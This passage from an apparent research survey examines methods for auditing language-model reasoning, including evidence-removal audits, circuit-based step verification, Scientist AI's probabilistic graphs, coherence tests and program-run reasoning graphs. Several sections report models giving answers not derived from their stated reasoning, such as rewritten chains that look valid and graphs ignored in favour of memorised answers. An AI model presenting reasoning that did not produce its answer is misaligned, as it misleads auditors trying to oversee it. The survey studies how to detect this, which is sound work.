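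Feng and colleagues also showed the model its failures and let it rewrite the chain. The share of chains that passed rose to 60% on the logic puzzles, 33% on the biomedical questions and 25% on tax law. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on the puzzles but rose by 0.6 points on the biomedical questions and 1.4 points on tax law. The rewriting mostly produced better arguments for much the same answers, so an auditor who sees only the final version may be checking a valid chain that did not produce the answer.

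### Removing the evidence for a step

A step can also cite evidence that doesn't support it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for this. A model writes its reasoning as a list of claims and cites a passage for each one. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the claim follows from the full text (p₁). A program then replaces the cited passage with a marker that the text is missing, and the verifier estimates the probability again (p₀). If the passage supports the claim, p₁ should be much higher than p₀.

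The audit compares two KL divergences, each between a pair of yes-or-no distributions. A claim passes if

D_KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) ≥ D_KL(0.75 ‖ p₀)

where 0.75 is the level of confidence that the researchers required. Suppose p₀ is 0.04. With p₁ at 0.90, the left side is 2.58 and the right side 1.86, so the claim passes. With p₁ at 0.60, the left side is only 1.27, and the audit flags the claim.

When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had to recall a value across 2,048 tokens of filler, 99.5% of the answers whose reasoning passed the audit were right, compared with 63.7% of those the audit flagged. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, 81–83% of the passing answers and 59–62% of the flagged ones were right, depending on how the researchers prepared the text. Only a fifth to a quarter of the QuALITY answers passed.

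Removing the evidence probably contributed little to these results. If p₀ is below 0.75 and the passage makes the claim more likely, the formula gives the same verdict as checking whether p₁ is at least 0.75. On QuALITY, the average probability without any evidence was about 0.04, so the results must have depended mostly on the verifier's ordinary reading of the full text. The removal matters for claims to which the verifier assigns a high probability even without the evidence. If someone cites an irrelevant page for "Paris is in France", p₁ and p₀ are both high, the left side of the formula is close to zero, and the audit flags the citation.

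The audit tests whether the passage supports the claim. It doesn't test whether the model that wrote the reasoning used the passage, because only the verifier receives the altered text. Testing that would require removing the passage from the first model's prompt and sampling its answer again. Karim and colleagues accept that their audit doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model could reach an answer first and then assemble a well-supported argument for it.

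The paper also describes models that work correctly through a problem and then report the wrong result. One model was asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". It went through the letters and kept a correct running count, but as the working grew longer, it gave 6 or 8 as its final answer. In a related task, a model had to recall a value from earlier in its prompt. When the model picked a wrong candidate, a probe could recover the right value from its activations in up to 74% of cases, compared with about 2% by chance. A checker would miss the counting mistake if it checked every step but not whether the final answer follows from the last one.

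### Predicting mistakes from the computation

All these checkers read the text. Zhao and colleagues asked whether a wrong step can also be detected from the computation inside the network. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), replaces the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and builds an attribution graph at the last token of each step. CRV summarises the graph as a list of numbers, and a classifier trained on labelled examples uses them to predict whether the step is wrong.

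Some of the numbers describe the whole graph, such as how many features are active and how uncertain the model is about the next token. Others describe the nodes, such as how strongly the features are active and in which layers. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as how densely arrows connect the nodes and how long the paths are from input to output.

For the artificial arithmetic and Boolean problems, Zhao and colleagues kept only steps where a larger language model and a program agreed on whether the step was correct. For GSM8K, they relied on the language model. In a check on the artificial problems, people agreed with that model on 84.1% of steps and with one another on 87.3%. Most disagreements were about steps after an initial mistake. The researchers therefore discarded everything after the first wrong step in each chain, so their results don't cover accumulation errors.

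The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Steps that were wrong | AUROC of the best other method | AUROC of CRV | Right steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37.1% |
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79.2% |
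| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% | 79.6% |

CRV beat every other method on all three tasks, but some of those methods were weak. The probes that Zhao and colleagues trained on the model's activations scored only 53–56%. On Boolean logic and GSM8K, the best probes used the token embeddings, which the network has before it computes anything. The strongest of the other methods were simple scores from the model's output probabilities or logits, which need no training on examples of mistakes.

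Mistakes are rare, so even a verifier with a good AUROC raises many false alarms. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are wrong. To catch 114 of them, CRV would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. On GSM8K, about 8% of the flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 6.6% of all steps.

CRV also needs training examples from each kind of task. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0% on GSM8K, below the 62.6% of a simple score called energy, which uses only the model's logits. After training on Boolean logic, it scored 44.4%, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks scored 70.6% on GSM8K, about as well as one trained only on GSM8K. One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of mistake if it has seen examples of each, but an auditor wouldn't have those examples for an unfamiliar kind of problem.

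The graph's shape contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues left out the numbers that describe it, the score on arithmetic fell by 1.6 points, from 92.5% to 90.9%. Leaving out the numbers about the nodes lowered it by 4.2 points. The three groups of numbers overlap, so each drop understates what its group could do alone. Still, most of the signal seems to be available from how strongly features are active and how sure the model is, so a person looking at the arrows would have trouble seeing the mistake.

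Some of the signal is present before the model writes the step. A graph built at the end of the previous step scored 86.0% on arithmetic, and on GSM8K it did as well as the later graph. This earlier graph may show that the model is at a difficult point, where mistakes are common, or that it has already started to plan the wrong operation. It can't be a record of how the step went wrong, because the model hasn't written the step yet.

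In one case, the researchers used the graph to correct a mistake. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly got 14 for the inner bracket, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and 98 + 7 = 105. It should have added 7 to 14 before multiplying, but 7 × 14 is 98, so checking that calculation alone would miss the error. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. They set the feature to zero and ran the model again from that point. It then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

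In a second case, Zhao and colleagues corrected an answer of −42 to −41 by strengthening a multiplication feature. These interventions are good evidence that the features influenced the model's choice of operation, so they help in following its reasoning. They don't show that an active multiplication feature means a step is wrong, since the same activity would be appropriate one step later. Zhao and colleagues present the interventions as a proof of concept and describe CRV as a research tool, because it needs far more computation than other methods.

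CRV's classifier gives each step a risk score but doesn't prove that the step is correct. A proof that 14 + 7 comes next would cite the brackets in the expression and the rule for evaluating them, and anyone could check it without access to Llama. The classifier can miss mistakes because some wrong steps have graphs very similar to those of correct ones. An auditor could still use the score to decide which steps to check first on tasks where the classifier has seen enough labelled mistakes.

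## Systems designed to reason over a graph

The methods described so far draw graphs of models that weren't designed around one. Developers can instead build a graph into the system, so that the reasoning has to pass through nodes people can read. In one proposed design, the nodes are statements with probabilities, and the answer is an average over them. In others, the nodes are operations, and an ordinary computer program runs the graph to get the answer.

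### Statements that are true or false

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would answer questions without having goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics of the design but reports no experiments.

The variables are statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and each is either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a statement. "Hello!" is not, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is. A neural network called the Predictor, or Q, takes a statement y and a context x and estimates the probability that y is true given x, written Q(y | x). Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability obtained by starting with a broad range of causal theories, giving shorter ones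 more weight, and updating on a fixed set of data.

Q can answer a question directly, in one pass through the network, or by way of intermediate statements. Another trained model, the Explainer, suggests a few statements relevant to the question and may arrange them in a graph of their dependencies. Q gives each statement a probability, and a program randomly sets the statement to true or false according to that probability. Q then gives the probability of y given those values, and the final answer is the average of these probabilities over many draws.

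Suppose a newspaper has reported that a bridge is closed. Let y be "the bridge is closed" and z be "the newspaper checks its reports". If Q gives z a probability of 0.7, and gives y a probability of 0.9 when z is true and 0.2 when it is false, the average is

Q(y) = Σ_z Q(z) × Q(y | z) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

With 100 random draws, the average has a standard error of about 0.03. The formula is the law of total probability, which also gave the probability of an answer as a sum over chains of thought. If Q gives 0.5 as its direct answer, its probabilities contradict each other. The training objective penalises such contradictions, so a fully trained Predictor should give the same answer directly as it does through the formula.

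The system can return the intermediate statements with the answer. An auditor would see that the answer of 0.69 depends heavily on the newspaper's habits. Adding "the newspaper does not check its reports" to the context should lower the answer to 0.2.

Agreement between the two routes doesn't show that an intermediate statement is relevant. Suppose the Explainer outputs "it snowed in Oslo yesterday" instead. Q should give the closed bridge a probability of 0.69 whether or not it snowed, so the average is again 0.69, whatever the chance of snow. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation and not as a source of truth, and a coherent Q would give the same answer with any choice of statements. An auditor therefore has to check how much the answer changes when a statement switches from true to false. It drops from 0.9 to 0.2 for the newspaper statement and stays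 at 0.69 for the snow statement.

### Reports and facts

Most text records what people have said, which may be false. Before training, the Scientist AI pipeline would convert every source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements would count as facts. Almost everything else would become a record that a named source said something at a particular time. For example, the data would state as a fact that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards would be a separate statement, which Q would evaluate.

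Whenever a record says that someone claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its intermediate statements. A network that only learns to continue text could just predict what people will say about the bridge, but the extra variable makes Q estimate whether the bridge is closed. Bengio and colleagues expect such variables to dominate because one fact can explain many reports, though they present this as an assumption that developers should test. For example, a closed bridge accounts for a newspaper article, a council notice and a driver's complaint, which would otherwise need three explanations.

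Training also gives Q no reward for what happens after it answers, which is why the paper's title calls the Predictor disinterested. Q may predict that publishing a forecast would start a bank run, but training must not favour a version of Q because its forecasts prevent or cause one. A separate program withholds an answer if Q estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

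### Sampling explanations in proportion to their probability

The Explainer resembles an earlier way of training chains of thought. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu and colleagues (2023) treated the chain as a hidden variable and used generative flow networks (GFlowNets) to train a language model to sample chains according to how well they explain an answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model toward high-scoring outputs, whereas a GFlowNet learns to produce each output with probability proportional to its score.

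For the pizza problem, a chain's score would be the probability that the model writes it times the probability that the model then gives the known answer. Chains that begin with 32 have a total score of 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, and those that begin with 22 have 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. Given the answer 48, a perfectly trained sampler would therefore begin about 98% of its chains with 32 and the rest with 22. A model trained only for the highest score could end up always writing the same chain.

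The difference between averaging over theories and settling on one matters more when several explanations are plausible. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will cause harm, a system that averages over both will warn of it, but a system that has settled on one may not. The original 2025 plan for Scientist AI suggested using GFlowNets to sample both causal theories and short explanations.

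Hu's chains are still text, so their probabilities measure how likely the model is to write particular words. A model might write "2 × 16 = 32" with probability 0.5 and "the large pizzas have 32 slices" with probability 0.4, but neither number is the probability that the large pizzas have 32 slices. In Scientist AI, Q would estimate the probability that the statement is true, so both wordings should get a probability close to 1.

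### Whether current models are coherent

Nobody trains today's language models to satisfy the law of total probability across separate questions. Potash (2026) tested whether seven of them do so anyway in *Latent Coherence*. One type of problem, much like the bridge example, describes the track records of up to three sources and their reports on a claim. The hidden variable is whether one source is careful or careless. Other problems involve three possible faults in a machine, a table of counts, or a claim with several linked parts.

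Each model gave the probability of the claim, the probability of each hidden state, and the probability of the claim given each state. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Potash then compared the direct answer with the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each state. The gap was measured in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. The gap between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.69 is 0.80 in log-odds.

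A gap can arise because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question or because its judgements really conflict. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted across them. The last column gives the average distance between the direct answer and the correct probability, which Potash could calculate for every problem.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Error of the direct answer |
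|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two most coherent models had average gaps of less than two percentage points. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. It can exceed the average gap because Potash calculated it on a subset of the questions and gave larger gaps more weight. GLM's gap came mostly from wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's judgements would still disagree if it were asked again.

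Coherence is much easier to achieve than accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's error was about four times the average gap between its two answers, and a model that answered 0.5 to every question would be perfectly coherent. A large gap is still a useful warning, because it means that at least one of the two answers is wrong, and an auditor could check for it without knowing the right answer. The direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when the gap was at most 0.1.

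The results are less encouraging for the idea that going through intermediate statements improves an answer. Where Gemini's gap was large, its weighted average was usually closer to the truth than its direct answer, but for Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was closer on average. DeepSeek's mistakes in those cases were mainly in the probabilities of the hidden states, so averaging over them made the result worse. None of these models had the training that Scientist AI would have. Potash also chose the hidden variables, so the experiment did not test how well an Explainer would choose them.

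All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the artificial problems that stated every probability. The gaps were larger when a problem used words such as "usually" or required a model to combine several linked claims. For claims that required combining others and had only verbal evidence, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok, Gemini and GLM used 4,400 to 7,200.

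In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) studied a related skill, updating probabilities as evidence arrives. They first looked for basic contradictions by treating a model's probabilities as prices for bets. If a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, someone could sell it both bets for 1.10, although together they pay exactly 1. They then compared the models' updates with those Bayes' rule requires, in a game of twenty questions and in an invented world of protein classes.

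Without reasoning, the models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact posterior when it had a formula and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they also came close when there was no exact formula. The two papers use different tasks, which probably explains the apparent conflict with Potash's finding about reasoning length. In the protein world, the correct answer follows from fixed distributions, and Potash's models also did well when they only had to calculate. Turning vague evidence into consistent numbers is probably harder than the calculation.

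When a model writes code to update its probabilities, a person can inspect the code and rerun it. The code does the calculation instead of the network, although the network may still supply the starting probabilities.

### Graphs that a program runs

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) have models write a graph in place of a chain of thought, and a program does the whole calculation. For the pizza problem, the graph would have four number nodes (2, 16, 2 and 8), two multiplication nodes and one addition node. Each operation lists its input nodes. The program runs the operations in order and returns the value of the last node, 48.

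Anyone can change the 16 to 18 to see what this graph implies for a different pizza, and the program will return 52 every time. The missing edges also represent real independences, since the program's result for the small pizzas can't depend on the large ones. But these independences apply only to the calculation, and the language model's mistakes in writing the two multiplications may still be related.

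The researchers trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters in two stages. The models first imitated example graphs, most of them made by GPT-4o. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward graphs that had a valid format, gave the right answer and shared nodes with a reference graph. For the two sets of proofs, they rewarded graphs that used the right facts and connected them correctly. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

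| Problems | Graphs, both stages | Graphs, imitation only | Written chains, imitation | Written chains, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic with altered operations (GSM8k+) | 35 | 33 | 24 | 8 |
| Generated arithmetic (iGSM) | 59 | 47 | 49 | 32 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19 | 14 | 40 | 61 |
| Science proofs (Entailment) | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Proofs from facts and rules (ProofWriter) | 61 | 48 | 48 | 10 |

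Graphs did best on four of the five sets. The proof comparison puts written chains at a disadvantage, because a solution counts only if the entire proof matches the reference. On MATH, written chains trained with reinforcement learning were right more than three times as often as graphs. Senatorov and colleagues note that models had probably seen many MATH problems before, and suggest that written chains make better use of remembered solutions. That may explain part of the difference. But a solution that introduces an unknown, considers several cases and rejects one is also hard to express as a fixed series of operations. The researchers acknowledge that their method suits only tasks that fit such a graph.

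Running the graph removes arithmetic mistakes but not mistakes in deciding what to calculate. On GSM8k+, wrong operations or formulas caused 72–87% of the failures. For example, a graph that adds 2 and 16 to count the slices in two large pizzas with 16 slices each will run without error, even though it should multiply the numbers.

*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) restricts the language model even further. The system proves statements in three areas of elementary mathematics: identities proved by induction, inequalities between polynomials, and divisibility. A small model with 135 million parameters chooses one operator at a time from a list of 194 and supplies its arguments. A symbolic program carries out the operation exactly and returns the new state of the problem, and the model chooses again. Another program turns the finished chain of operations into a Lean proof, which the Lean checker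 accepts or rejects.

To show that x² + 6x + 13 is always positive, for example, the system might choose an operator that subtracts a square. Subtracting (x + 3)² leaves 4, so the original expression equals a square plus 4, which is always positive. The model has to identify the right kind of step, and the symbolic program does the algebra.

Zhou and Li chose this division of labour because one wrong number can invalidate a whole proof, so the risk grows with every number a model has to write. SCOPE proved 191 of 218 test problems (87.6%), with an average of about six decisions per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes complete Lean proofs, proved 18. The comparison favours SCOPE because it receives the problems in its own format, uses the symbolic program, and was trained on problems of the same three types.

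SCOPE also shows how readable steps can help developers find a fault. An earlier version proved only 117 problems, and in all 101 failures the first mistake was in the last step. The right choice for that step depended on what remained of the expression, but the software was giving the model the state from one step earlier. Giving it the current state raised the number proved to 191. Giving the last step more weight in training lowered that number.

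With 220 operators, the system also proved 2,132 problems from Lean-Workbook, a public collection, or 60% of the 3,536 that the researchers could grade. Each new kind of problem may need new operators and code to carry them out and translate them into Lean.

Coppola's *The Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network* (2024) combines logic with probabilities and can draw conclusions without a language model. Its graph alternates between two kinds of node. An "and" node is true if all the conditions of a rule hold, and an "or" node combines different reasons for the same conclusion. Belief propagation spreads the probabilities through the graph. It isn't guaranteed to converge, but it reliably did in Coppola's experiments.

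Coppola argues that such a network can't hallucinate because it can return only answers that it can explain. The explanation may still be wrong. If a rule treats a bridge as closed whenever a newspaper reports that it is, the network will give a false answer when the report is wrong, even though anyone can trace how it reached that answer.

| System | What a node is | What produces or checks the answer | Range of problems |
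|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | A statement with a probability | A neural network, averaging over statements | In theory, any question about something true or false |
| Structural Chain-of-Thought | A number, an operation or a proof step | A program that runs the graph; for proofs, a comparison with a reference | Arithmetic and short proofs |
| SCOPE | An operator and its arguments | A symbolic program and Lean | Parts of elementary mathematics |
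| Boolean Bayesian network | A logical statement or a rule | Belief propagation | Questions that its facts and rules cover |

Systems in which a program fixes what each node means have narrow ranges. Scientist AI could cover almost anything because its nodes are ordinary sentences, but no program can check whether Q interprets a sentence as a person would.

### Whether a model uses its own graph

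An answer must depend on the graph if a program calculates it from the graph, but it may not if the model writes the graph and then states the answer itself. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov et al., 2026) tests the second case. A program works out the answer that the model's graph implies and compares it with the answer the model gives. The researchers then edit the graph, for example by replacing an operation, and ask the model again. A model passes the strictest version of the test if its answer matches the graph both before and after the edit.

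Senatorov and colleagues applied this test to versions of their models that also write an answer. After both stages of training, the models passed 48% of the time on iGSM, 40% on MATH and 52% on ProofWriter. These rates are higher than those after imitation alone, which is evidence that the second stage made the models rely more on their graphs. But about half of the cases fail, so the paper's conclusion that its models tend to derive their answers from the graphs is too strong.

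The iGSM result also shows why agreement is weak evidence. The models' written answers and the answers from running their graphs differed in accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but fewer than half of the cases passed once the researchers edited the graphs.

No model passed even once on GSM8k+, a set made from a well-known collection of school problems by changing what the arithmetic symbols mean. For example, a prompt might say that a + b now means a + b − 2. With only that change, the pizza graph would give 32 + 16 = 46. When the researchers ran Qwen3-4B's graphs, 44% gave the right answer under the new rules. The model's written answers were right only 0.2% of the time, but 42% of them matched the answers to the original problems. The model had built a graph for the new problem and then written the answer to the old one, probably from memory.

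In a September 2026 test, researchers replaced the causal graph given to models with a different one. This changed 90.1% of the answers when the models saw only the graph, but only 28.1% when they also saw the original premise. The models could evidently use the graph, but they often relied on the premise when it was available.

This suggests making a model use its graph by hiding the original question from whatever produces the answer. A programmer can do this with a cascade of model calls, but any information missing from the graph is then lost.

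Even then, the graph might not show how the model solved the problem. A model that remembers the answer 48 could write a graph that multiplies 6 by 8, and the program would return the right number. Senatorov and colleagues rewarded overlap with reference graphs to discourage such shortcuts. But when they removed this reward for Qwen3-4B on GSM8k+, accuracy stayed at about 44%, so an auditor can't tell from the final number whether the reward discouraged shortcuts. In SCOPE, someone who only wants a valid proof has less need to know how the model chose its steps, because Lean checks them either way.

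### The network behind the nodes

In Scientist AI, an opaque neural network supplies every probability. An auditor who wants to know why Q gives 0.9 can ask the Explainer for further statements, such as whether a reporter visited the bridge, and the 0.9 becomes an average over those statements. The network also supplies each new probability. An auditor can therefore use the graph to trace how a conclusion follows from smaller judgements, but not how the network made the smallest ones.

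Bengio and colleagues argue that a misleading explanation would be hard to maintain, because its probabilities would conflict with one another and training would penalise the conflict. They accept that this doesn't fully solve the problem of finding out what a network knows, since its activations might contain beliefs it can't express as statements.

Coherence also can't guarantee that a variable's label matches how the model uses it. Suppose Q has reversed the meaning of z, so that it treats "the newspaper checks its reports" as the opposite. Q now gives z a probability of 0.3, and gives the closed bridge a probability of 0.2 when z is true and 0.9 when it is false. The average is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69, as before. The total-probability test passes, but a reader of the explanation will think that newspapers that check their reports are usually wrong about bridges.

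The paper's reply is that the same words occur in many other statements. Q also has to handle paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and a reversed meaning would soon clash with some of them. The theory would also be longer, because it would have to explain why this sentence is an exception. This is a good reason to expect common words to keep their usual meaning, but a weaker one for statements about things that few records mention, or about intentions, which nobody can observe directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest tests that developers could run, such as checking that Q gives the same probability to a sentence and its translation.

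The paper's argument for safety also depends on how the network's errors combine. The paper proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a Predictor whose answers would lead to a specified harm despite the release check. This limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, multiplied by a bound on how much training could increase that share. The paper acknowledges that neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice.

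To show why the first should be tiny, they imagine a harmful chatbot that Q would have to misjudge as safe 100 times with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem holds without independence, but this estimate depends on it. If a single misunderstanding of the word "harm" causes all the mistakes, the share could be as high as 1%.

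The meaning of the labels also depends on the stage that turns sources into facts and reports. The paper specifies what this stage must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and leaves attacks on this stage for future work. Software would have to process an enormous amount of text and decide, for example, whether a table in a medical paper is a measurement or only a claim about one.

If the software files "the bridge is closed" as a fact when a newspaper only claimed it, the mistake would be hard to correct later, because Bayesian updating treats recorded facts as certain. The target probability for that statement is then exactly 1, so other evidence that the bridge is open can't lower it, and even a perfectly trained Q would reproduce the error. Bengio and colleagues recommend checking the data for suspicious records and treating doubtful cases as reports.
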